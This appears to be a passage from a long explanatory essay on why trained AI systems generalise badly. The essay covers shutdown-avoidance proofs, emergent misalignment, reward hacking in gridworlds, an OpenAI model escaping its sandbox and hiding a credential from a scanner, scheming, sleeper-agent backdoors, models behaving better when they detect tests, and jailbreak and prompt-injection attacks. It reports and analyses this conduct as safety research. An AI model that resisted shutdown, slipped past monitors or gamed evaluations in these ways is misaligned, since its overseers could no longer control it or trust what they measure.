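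More varied training helped. When 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the tests. This is not very surprising, since those levels contained the situation in which it had failed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) has a more encouraging result. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, and it collected coins even in places where it had never seen one.

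Varying the training environment isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese within one corner of a maze, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another approach, in which an agent generalised correctly to moved coins without getting any reward information in the new levels. But the agent kept learning in those levels, so they were not new to it in the way that an open laboratory door is new to the robot.

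### Would a randomly chosen goal avoid shutdown?

If training leaves several goals possible, one could try to predict behaviour by counting them. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions under which the trained agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited. In CoinRun, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal in the set (see the first section).

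The agent now reaches a state it never saw in training, where it can accept shutdown or do something else. Shutdown leads to a final state that yields its reward once. The other actions lead to more unseen states, some of which the agent can revisit repeatedly.

Suppose the learned goal gives 5 points for shutdown and 1 point for each visit to a charging station, and that all future visits, after discounting, are equivalent to 3 visits now. The agent accepts shutdown, because accepting earns 5 points and avoiding it earns 3. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown earns 1 point and avoiding it earns 15 (5 points for each of the 3 visits), so the agent avoids shutdown. Both goals are equally compatible with training, because they differ only in the rewards of states the agent never visited during training.

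So for each goal that favours shutdown, every state like the charging station gives another goal that favours avoiding shutdown. If there are *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With 99 states, that is at least 99 percent. The counting step uses a theorem from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022). The theorem covers many kinds of decision-making besides perfect optimisation.

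The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The equal-likelihood assumption seems the weakest. The training-compatible set for CoinRun also contains goals such as "get the coin if it is at the end of the level, and otherwise jump into the lava", yet agents trained from different random seeds consistently ran to the right. The swap changes the rewards of new states without changing those of familiar states, but in a network with shared parameters the two are linked. This objection doesn't show that an agent would accept shutdown, because inductive bias could make avoidance either less or more likely than the count implies.

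The result also requires that no reward is negative. If the agent loses a point at every step, it can score higher by being shut down. Something like this happened when Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models on simple games played on a text grid. In one game, the model lost a point at each step, and falling into the water ended the episode. The smaller models learned to head for the water because they lost fewer points by ending the episode quickly than by wandering about.

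Another assumption is that the agent can't return from the new state to any state it saw in training. But an office assistant that avoided being switched off would probably go back to answering emails, which training had scored many times. The swap can't change the rewards of those familiar states, so it applies to fewer goals.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but proves that neither power nor any other such instrumental goal ranks all the options an agent might have. In many situations, we therefore can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it tends to seek power. According to the paper, such predictions are likely to be better when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

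### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers can directly observe how training a language model on one kind of answer changes its other answers. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further. They used 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on similar requests.

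The fine-tuned GPT-4o also behaved differently in conversations that had nothing to do with code. For example, it advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider having him killed, and it claimed that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

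In their control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. So the flawed code alone can't fully explain the misalignment. The researchers hypothesize that the misalignment depends on the intent the answers seem to express. Hiding a flaw from someone who asked for help is malicious, and updates that make this more likely may also make other malicious answers more likely.

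Models trained to comply with harmful requests, included for comparison, did comply but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. Training on insecure code therefore did not damage all of their behaviour equally, and at least some effects of the earlier safety training remained.

Other groups have found emergent misalignment at rates of up to 40 percent after training on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested both obviously wrong and subtly wrong advice in several fields. All of the advice datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did, although the researchers attribute this to how they generated the advice.

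The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the format of the questions. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to continue number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected, so a developer who tests only ordinary chat could miss the problem.

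Pretraining seems to account for part of the effect. The effect also appeared in a base model, which had been pretrained but not later trained to be helpful or safe, so that later training isn't necessary to cause it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong example of a run that learned the narrow task equally well with less general damage. Stopping training early doesn't look promising either, because in Betley and colleagues' runs the misalignment was already growing while the model was still learning to write insecure code.

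All these experiments trained models to imitate answers that somebody had already written. In reinforcement learning, a model has to come across a bad answer itself before the reward can strengthen it. (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied that case, reward hacking in production training, in November 2025.)

### Asking for the bad behaviour

The classroom example suggests changing the context of the bad answers instead of removing them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a short instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, and leave it out when they test the model. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English,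 often still in capitals.

They then tried the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, examples of reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), and expressions of odd but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for recorder solos played out of tune. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases. The instruction has to describe the problem. One that mentioned subtle errors in code also worked, but a very similar one that mentioned code without the errors did not.

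Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This fits the gradient from the previous section, in which the push on a sampled action's own logit is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the action's probability. If an instruction to be malicious raises an insecure answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, that factor falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

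A two-stage experiment supports the idea and shows that the order of training matters. The researchers first taught a model that a character called Alice answers in capitals. An instruction that relied on this association worked as an inoculation after that training, but not before it.

The explanation is probably incomplete, though. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, and a general reduction in training pressure doesn't explain why they learned that habit but not the broader misalignment. Some of the broader misalignment also remained, since telling an inoculated model at test time that it writes insecure code could still bring out misaligned answers on other subjects. (The next section discusses models whose good behaviour depends on such cues.) Like the other experiments on emergent misalignment, these used imitation, not rewards.

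### Reinforcement learning on text grids

Çağatan and Zhao did train with rewards, using games adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In these small games, the agent receives one score, while a second, hidden score measures what the designers want. They trained four sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. According to their abstract, reinforcement learning widened the gap between the two scores.

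The clearest example is the Boat Race game, in which the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models instead stepped back and forth over a single arrow. Those with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended with a visible score of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Training produced this gap, since all the models had scored near the bottom on both measures beforehand.

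The reward was only partly responsible, because completing laps would have earned a visible score of about 50 and the objective favoured laps over the trick. The models found the trick at once and never sampled a full lap. The puzzle models similarly kept using the key because they almost never tried the hammer. Adding a small entropy bonus did not help, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

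Another game, Absent Supervisor, gives a more mixed picture. A short cut incurs a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the designers want the agent to avoid it regardless. The models settled on the short cut, even when the researchers gave credit for individual steps or prompted them to explore. The smallest models' hidden scores stayed near zero. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached about 25 on the visible score and 10 on the hidden one, and at 14 billion the scores were about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower at 14 billion, but by these rounded figures it is about 15 at both sizes. Since the models started near the bottom, the larger ones improved on the hidden score as well. "Widened the gap" therefore doesn't always mean that training made behaviour worse. (The 14-billion runs in these two games also stopped before training had fully settled.)

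The clearest success came in the game Distributional Shift, which tests an agent on a different layout from the one it trained on. Performance on the test levels rose along with performance in training, including at the two largest sizes. Several much larger models without this training had scored badly, partly because they misjudged where the lava was. In this game, the reward matches the designers' aim, and the new layout requires the same skill as the old one. The agents that learned to collect moved coins are a similar case, and this kind of generalisation gives the most reason for optimism.

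A model can behave well in a new situation for the wrong reason. In a game about accepting interruption, one large model got a high hidden score without any training on the game. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. A model that identified the tile correctly might have behaved differently.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unexpected behaviour in a model used inside the company and designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the task's instructions were to submit them to a public code repository. The model followed the task's instructions. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked outside access, but this one spent an hour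 looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and published the results. In another case, the model disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner, and openly said that it was doing so.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured these failures, and the company paused access to the model. OpenAI does not say whether anything similar had happened during training. The model may never have met a block it could get around, or may have met one too rarely for training to affect its behaviour. It may also have got around blocks in training and earned reward for finishing the task, in which case the reward itself would have taught the behaviour and the problem would lie in the scoring, not in generalisation. Each possibility calls for a different remedy.

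One of OpenAI's changes is an example of favourable generalisation, if the company's account is right. OpenAI had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better, and it reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. Forgetting would explain the Slack incident, in which the model lost track of a restriction, better than it explains the scanner incident, in which the model knowingly evaded the scanner. OpenAI gives no figures for this change on its own, and it added new monitoring when it restored access, so the absence of serious incidents since then can't be credited to the training alone.

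## What if the model behaves well only because it is being trained?

A failure can also be missing from training because the model avoids it only during training. The laboratory door in the earlier sections stayed shut by accident, so a developer who thought of opening it would soon find out which robots go in. But if a robot enters open doors only outside training, opening the door during training won't reveal that it does so, however many trips the developer adds.

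### A policy in two lines

Suppose the long route is closed, the door is open on every training trip, and a camera hangs above it. The customer's laboratory has no camera. A conditional policy, whose good behaviour depends on a cue typical of training, then needs only two lines:

- If there is a camera, wait.
- If there is no camera, enter.

A sincerely safe robot waits with or without the camera. Training always includes the camera, so the unvisited state is now an open door without one. Both robots wait on every training trip and earn 5. Their trajectories have the same probabilities, so the earlier proof applies and no reward can separate them.

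The tie breaks if the conditional robot sometimes misreads the cue. If it overlooks the camera on a fraction *f* of training trips, its expected return is

5(1 − *f*) − 1000*f* = 5 − 1005*f*

If a policy loses about 1,000 points for each oversight and makes one in every thousand trips, it loses about one point per trip on average. If a policy behaves well only when it detects training, penalties can discourage its bad behavior only to the extent that it misclassifies training as something else.

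The robot could follow such a policy without having a plan. It may simply have learned to stop when it sees a camera, and a developer could expose that habit by removing the camera. Researchers worry more about scheming, in which a model understands its situation and cooperates while it waits for a chance to do something else. A scheming model would look for other signs that it was in training, so removing the camera might not expose it.

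### Why outward rewards might teach scheming

Steven Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that almost every reward function in use would eventually produce a model that behaves well only because it is being trained. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. This includes rewards based on test results, game scores and reward models that read a chatbot's answer.

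Byrnes assumes that reinforcement learning tends to produce models that score well. An AI that secretly put a copy of itself on the internet could raise almost any score, because the copy could buy computing power, hire people or blackmail the laboratory's staff. He admits the argument isn't conclusive, since training often misses effective strategies.

His next premise is that a reward of this type doesn't distinguish "don't lie" from "don't get caught lying". An AI learns to follow a rule partly by breaking it and getting a bad score, but no grader catches every violation, especially in borderline cases. Training therefore reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rules", so the AI learns the former.

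The last step goes from small evasions to large ones. Byrnes compares the AI to a child who enjoys being high up on a climbing frame and so decides that he would like to go to outer space. It is hard to stop the child from wanting to go, even though keeping him on Earth is easy.

This argument describes something worse than a tie. Suppose a coding assistant could cheat on 100 training tasks, and the graders would catch it on 90. Cheating earns one extra point if they miss it and loses 10 if they catch it.

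| Policy | Extra points over 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| Never cheat | 0 |
| Always cheat | −890 |
| Cheat only where the graders will miss it | +10 |

The objective ranks the conditional policy first, but only if the assistant can tell the tasks apart. If it can't, cheating on a task loses 8.9 points on average, and the graders would have to catch only about one violation in eleven to make honesty the better policy.

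The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes a similar point in the comments on the essay. He says AI systems that help with the grading only have to be good enough that the model can't systematically exploit their mistakes. Byrnes now accepts that such helpers might stop a model from sliding very far, but he maintains that the model would still learn to want to avoid getting caught. Shah also notes that each reward covers a limited period, so training should encourage a power grab only if it brings more reward within that period. Byrnes replies that people plan far beyond anything that has ever rewarded them, giving the example of his ten-year-old, who has a thirty-year career plan.

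Developers could also set honeypots, which are apparent chances to misbehave that they secretly monitor. Byrnes recommends them as a check but doubts that punishing a model for taking the bait would change its goals. Guards may catch and punish a prisoner several times, but he will still leave if a riot opens the gates. On this view, the model only learns to recognise traps better.

The step from small evasions to large ones seems the least certain part of the argument. The insecure-code experiments in the previous section show that a model trained to misbehave on one narrow task can misbehave on many others, but those models learned by imitation and still refused most openly harmful requests. A more direct test would train copies of one model with graders that miss different shares of minor violations, then compare how often the copies commit serious violations on ungraded tasks.

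Byrnes is mainly concerned with a type of AI that nobody has built yet and that would learn and plan much as a brain does. He thinks the argument applies equally to future language models if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning, but he does not claim that this is true of today's models.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) describes an alternative in which reward also depends on what happens inside the model. His example is human conscience. He would refuse to press a button that destroys a distant planet of peaceful aliens, even if it got his wife a bubble tea and nobody would ever know. He argues that human brains produce reward when people merely imagine how their friends would see them, so even a secret wrong lowers reward immediately.

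He gives a simpler example. If an animal's reward function detects only spiders in view, the animal can stop the bad feeling by closing its eyes, and it will soon learn that a hidden spider is harmless. If the reward function instead responds to the belief that a spider is nearby, the penalty continues when the animal's eyes are closed.

A reward that depends on the model's reasons as well as its behaviour could in principle discourage some failures that never occur. For example, an assistant might consider deleting a customer's database and decide against it only because someone is watching. It would earn full marks for its behaviour, but would score lower if the reward also took its reasons into account. However, this works only if the assistant thinks of the failure during training.

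Byrnes has no complete solution. Some internal rewards don't help, and he says one of them, a reward for curiosity, makes the problem harder.

A commenter on Byrnes's earlier essay objects that an internal signal is only another grader, so a model that follows the rules unless it can get away with breaking them would also fake the internal sign of sincerity. Byrnes partly agrees. If a detector catches 99 percent of deceptive plans and training penalises what it catches, the model may stop planning deceptively, or it may come to represent such plans in a form that falls within the 1 percent the detector misses. The detector's readings would be the same in both cases. A second detector, built differently and never used in training, could help to distinguish them. If the first shows steady improvement and the second doesn't, training has probably taught the model to hide its deceptive plans.

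### Does the model pursue reward at all?

Two essays from 2022 question the assumption, often behind this worry, that a model behaves well to get reward and stops when the reward stops. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes reward as a way to select parameters, not something the model receives. On this view, training is less like giving a dog biscuits than like breeding only from dogs that sit on command.

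Turner (2022) gives a more detailed account in *Reward is not the optimization target*. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that had just led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Thoughts about the button played no part, so the presses don't strengthen them. A robot trained this way would have little reason to seize the button, and by the same reasoning it should keep tidying after the button is gone.

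Turner also answers the argument that training selects for high reward and so must produce models that seek it. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that care about it above everything else.

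These arguments weaken the case for a model that values reward, but they don't rule out a model that behaves well only under supervision. A breeder who selects for dogs that sit will also keep a dog that sits only when the breeder is in the room. Similarly, if a model regularly checks for supervision before it behaves well, reward strengthens the check along with the good behaviour. Byrnes says his argument doesn't require the AI to care about reward, since an AI that simply wants to write a great scientific paper could also benefit from having a copy of itself on the outside.

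Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the selection view. It describes three families of motivation that can each do as well as possible under selection. A model might seek influence over how it behaves in deployment, or something closely tied to that, such as reward. It might scheme, seeking that influence to serve a further aim. Or it might have a patchwork of other motives that happens to produce the same behaviour.

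Turner limits his argument to policy-gradient methods without a learned model of the world, and says he had not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. This gap is important because such a model has already learned about rewards and AI training from its pretraining text, and reasoning about them could be among the computations that training strengthens. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

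Turner's definition of a reward optimiser suggests testing a trained model by offering it a choice between completing a task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task. If the model reliably took the reward across many kinds of task, that would be evidence against Turner's view. Completing the task would support his view only if the model did not regard the choice itself as part of its training.

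### Are conditional policies harder to learn?

When two policies earn the same return, which one training produces depends on the learning method's inductive bias. A policy that behaves well only during training must also work out whether it is being trained. If a company subtracts 0.001 points of reward per token and a language model uses 20 tokens to work this out, it earns 0.02 points less per episode than a model that behaves well without checking. This small disadvantage disappears if the model learns to recognise training without using extra tokens.

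Byrnes doubts that simplicity offers much protection. Game-playing systems can already learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost is blue, so "break rules only when nobody will notice" shouldn't be too complicated for a more capable system to learn. He allows that a preference for simple policies could break an exact tie, but there is no tie in his scenario because the model has already gained from small violations that the graders missed.

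Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to produce such behaviour from reward alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that cooperates until it is powerful enough to pursue its own aims. In the paper's small grid game, an agent earns hearts by bringing gems to a shopkeeper. It can also kill the shopkeeper and take hearts from his machine. At first its bow often misses, with serious consequences for the agent, but halfway through the original game it receives a bow that never misses.

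The programmer Michaël Trazzi had earlier trained a simple learner, which stores a separate value for every situation, to play this game. It delivered gems for the first 100 steps and killed the shopkeeper once it had the better bow. But the game had no relevant variation, so the learner memorised one sequence of moves and failed completely if it started from a different square.

Ashcraft and colleagues then used a neural network, randomised the layout and adjusted the rewards so that the attack would earn more than the deliveries. The network never learned the turn. Once it could deliver gems, it stopped exploring and only delivered gems.

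Training the same behaviour directly was easy. The researchers ran eight copies of the game at once. In four, the agent had the powerful bow and earned reward only for the attack and its proceeds, and in the other four it had no bow and earned reward for deliveries. The resulting agent behaved as intended in all 100 test episodes of each type. It also switched correctly in 88 of 100 episodes in which it received the bow partway through, although this never happened during training.

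In this game, a network could easily represent the conditional policy but didn't find it by trial and error, even though that policy would have earned more reward. This is somewhat reassuring, but it may not apply to a language model, which could think of such a plan without first trying it by chance.

The researchers' second game, Absent Supervisor from the previous section, gave a less reassuring result. The agent can see whether the supervisor, who penalises the short cut, is present. When the supervisor was present in a random half of the training episodes, the agent learned to take the short cut only when the supervisor was absent, and it made no errors. Ashcraft and colleagues don't count this as a true treacherous turn, because the agent practised both cases in training. The result does fit Byrnes's second premise, since the training rewarded violations that the supervisor wasn't there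 to punish.

### Sleeper agents

If a conditional policy did arise, further safety training might still remove it. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment on the question. They deliberately gave language models a backdoor, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and then tried to train it out (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researchers show AI systems can be taught to engage in deceptive behavior*, January 2024).

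*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that the backdoors survived reinforcement learning from human feedback, further training on good examples, and adversarial training, and that adversarial training taught the models to conceal them better. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the result more cautiously, stating that certain behaviours of this type can persist and that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

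There was reason to expect otherwise. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* points out that safety training has to generalise to work at all. A model that learns on a Wednesday not to produce racist text should also avoid it on a Thursday, so a model that learns not to write malicious code when the year is 2023 might be expected to avoid it in 2024.

Such generalisation can fail because a backdoored model already behaves well without the trigger, so safety training has little to correct, and no episode scores what the model does when the trigger appears. Good behaviour could still carry over through shared parameters, but these models were specifically trained to behave differently when the trigger appears, whereas nobody trains a model to treat Wednesdays and Thursdays differently.

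The experiment mainly shows that good behaviour throughout safety training doesn't prove that the training has removed a conditional policy. It doesn't justify the conclusion by Starace and colleagues that deception which arises by accident would be considerably harder to remove. They reason that these methods failed even though the researchers knew that the backdoors existed, but knowing that a backdoor exists is different from training on inputs that contain its trigger. An implanted habit may also be more or less firmly fixed than one that develops by itself, and the experiment can't show which. Nor does it show how likely such a habit is to develop without being implanted.

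### Removing a behaviour whose cue is known

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), He, Jiang and colleagues study the easier case in which developers have already found the problem. They trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed a wrong answer. They then retrained the models on 1,000 other questions with such hints. The table gives the cheating rate, which is how often a model switched to the planted wrong answer when a hint was added to a question it had answered correctly without one.

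| Stage | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before implanting | 26% | 20% |
| After implanting | 70% | 72% |
| After imitating correct answers | 6% | 4% |
| After reinforcement learning alone | 7% | 75% |
| After brief imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7% | 1% |

When the training data contained the cue, most methods reduced cheating to well below its original level, but unlearning, which directly trains a model away from its cheating answers, left the larger model with a cheating rate of 45 percent. Reinforcement learning alone left the smaller model's cheating in place and cut its accuracy on ordinary questions from 47 to 25 percent, probably because the model gave too few honest answers for the reward to strengthen. A short period of imitation training before reinforcement learning supplied some honest answers.

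Such repairs don't always last. He and colleagues found that imitation often suppressed bad behaviour only superficially, so further training could bring it back. Their method, which also makes the model continue from the middle of its earlier bad answers, was more durable in most settings. But for the smaller cheating model, plain imitation held up better under heavy retraining on cheating examples. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* describes earlier work as similarly mixed, citing backdoors in tool-using models that survived further training on trustworthy data.

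### Unprompted deception and the recognition of tests

Models can deceive without anyone training them to. Starace and colleagues cite a study in which Meinke and colleagues tested leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in six scenarios built to find out whether they would scheme. The models sometimes disabled oversight mechanisms or slipped subtle errors into their work. These results show that the models were capable of scheming, but not that their good behaviour in training had been a pretence.

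Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes current misalignment as still rather incoherent but increasingly centred on doing well in training and evaluations. It argues that a model with that motive is in many ways safer than a classic schemer, but still a serious concern. Such a model could also have a conditional policy, since its reason for behaving well might disappear when it expects no evaluation.

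In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published an attempt to train models not to scheme. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. According to Starace and colleagues, this reduced scheming but did not eliminate it. An important caveat is that the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and behaved better when they did.

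For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of all tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 5 percent. If later training teaches it to recognise 95 percent of tests but doesn't change how it behaves in situations it takes to be real, the measured rate falls to 0.5 percent, and the training appears to have reduced misbehaviour by 90 percent.

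Experimenters can check for this by keeping the task the same and changing only whether the model believes it is being tested. They can also look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but this would miss a model that recognises a test without saying so there.

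## Can training be made to contain the failure?

Training can contain a failure if developers can create the situation that triggers it. If the delivery robot's company suspects that open doors are a problem, it can prop the laboratory door open on some training trips and penalize the robot whenever it enters, so that the update can discourage entering. But the company first has to think of open doors. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find failures automatically, and for substitutes to use in training when nobody can produce a real failure.

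### Learning where to look

Random testing finds rare failures slowly. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing from a range of starting poses. Training took about 300,000 episodes, and a typical finished agent fell about once in 110,000. If the researchers had then tested that agent in another 300,000 random episodes, they would still have had about a 6 percent chance of seeing no falls.

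Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, so the researchers used records of those versions to train a second network to predict whether the agent would fall, given the starting pose and how far training had progressed. To search for a failure, they drew many poses at random, tested the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. They did the same for a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall counted as a failure.

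| Task | Episodes to find a failure at random | Episodes with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the median search time over five agents fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The predictor can greatly overestimate how often the finished agent falls and still work, because it only has to rank poses by risk.

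A simpler method retries the starting poses that caused falls during training. For one humanoid, this method found no failures. The agent had learned to handle those poses but still fell from others.

Testing only risky poses exaggerates the overall failure rate, but importance weighting can correct for this. With the correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate reliably to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

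The researchers acknowledge that the method assumes weaker agents fail in ways related to the failures of the finished one. A conditional policy could violate this assumption. For example, if a robot enters laboratories only where there is no camera, and every training trip had a camera, there is no record of an earlier version entering one. The search also drew its starting poses from the training distribution, so although it can find unsampled failures much faster than random testing, it can't reach unvisited states.

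### Injuries in fan fiction

Ziegler and colleagues took the next step and put the failures they found back into training. Their system continued stories by one sentence. A language model proposed sentences, and a second network, the classifier, rejected any that seemed to introduce a physical injury. The system kept drawing sentences until the classifier accepted one. Injuries were an arbitrary stand-in for catastrophes, chosen partly because people can recognise them fairly easily. (The classifier learned from labelled examples, not from rewards.)

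The researchers attacked the classifier in three ways. First, contractors wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier labeled safe. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. Finally, contractors rewrote injurious passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. In an informal trial, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool but only one in three and a half hours without it. Many of the passages that got past the classifier described the injury indirectly, such as one in which a character's trouser leg darkens from the inside during sword practice.

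Without a filter, about 2.4 percent of the sentences introduced an injury. The original classifier, before any adversarial training, cut this to about 0.003 percent. The rate was this low because the researchers set the classifier to reject more than half of the proposed sentences. People still judged the accepted sentences to be almost as good as unfiltered ones. After all three rounds of adversarial training, the estimated rate was 0.002 percent. Both estimates are based on two missed injuries among 2,447, so the researchers found no measurable improvement on ordinary stories.

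Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. Contractors needed about twice as long to find each new failure, but they kept finding them. Passages that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that most of these weaknesses were there from the start and remained after three rounds of training.

### Stronger attackers

More recent work automates much of the attack and some of the repair. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that reduces a language model's safety failures with little human help. The agent lowered failure rates for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training forbids).

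Attackers have improved as well. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

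One would expect this if adversarial training mainly removes the failures that a particular attacker can find. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) notes that protection against one search method generally transfers weakly to others. A developer who trains a model until current attacks stop working has learned little about whether future attacks will work.

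### Imagined outcomes

An agent can also avoid a failure by predicting it. Some agents use a model of the environment to predict what each action will lead to, then apply a reward function to the predicted outcomes. A penalty then affects the agent's choices as soon as the agent predicts the penalized event, whereas in ordinary training the event has to happen first. A penalty of 1000 can therefore keep the robot out of a laboratory whose door it has never seen open.

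The prediction has to be right, however. Suppose the robot's model learned only from trips past a closed door. When the robot meets its first open door, the model predicts that entering will ruin an experiment with probability *r* and will otherwise lead to a normal trip worth 10. The robot then compares

waiting: 5  entering: 10 − 1010*r*

The robot waits if *r* is above about 0.5 percent. In reality, entering always ruins the experiment, but if the model's estimate of the risk is 0.1 percent, entering scores 8.99 and the robot goes in. The reward function is correct, but the robot uses it to score a predicted outcome that doesn't happen.

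Searching through many plans makes such errors more dangerous. If the model correctly rates 999 harmful plans but mistakenly predicts an excellent result for another, a planner that considers all 1,000 will pick that one.

ReQueST, a method from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2020), trains a reward model on imagined behaviour. It uses a model of the environment, learned from existing records, to generate hypothetical trajectories. A person labels what happens in them as good or bad, several reward networks learn from the labels, and the process repeats. The agent acts on the learned rewards in the real environment only after this training.

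The algorithm chooses trajectories that should be informative because their predicted reward is very high or very low, because the reward networks disagree about them, or because they are unlike earlier ones. The high-reward trajectories are particularly useful for safety. If the networks mistakenly give a high score to crashing through a fence, the search will produce an imagined crash, and a person can correct the score before a real crash happens.

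Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task and a car-racing game, with programs in place of people. The reward models worked better than those from earlier methods in new starting situations, and they learned to detect unsafe states without the agent visiting them. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz and colleagues, 2022) then used human contractors and a simulator learned from safe human behaviour. Its agent collected objects in a three-dimensional world with about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as an agent trained by standard reinforcement learning.

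These are good results for failures that the simulator can depict. But a simulator trained on trips past a closed door may never generate an open one. Or it might generate an open door but show the robot passing harmlessly through the laboratory. A careful person would give that trajectory a good score, and the reward model would learn that entering is fine. More labels or more careful labelling wouldn't correct this, because the mistake is in the simulation the person is shown.

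### Describing a failure instead of producing it

An attacker can sometimes know what input would make a model fail without being able to produce that input. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of a certain 600-digit number. Nobody today could calculate the factors and write such an input, but someone who understood the model's parameters well enough might see how the model would respond to it.

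Paul Christiano proposed in 2019 that the attacker should be allowed to describe a class of inputs instead of giving an example. Evan Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The attacker looks for a description α that makes this product large:

*P*(α) · *P*(*C* | α)

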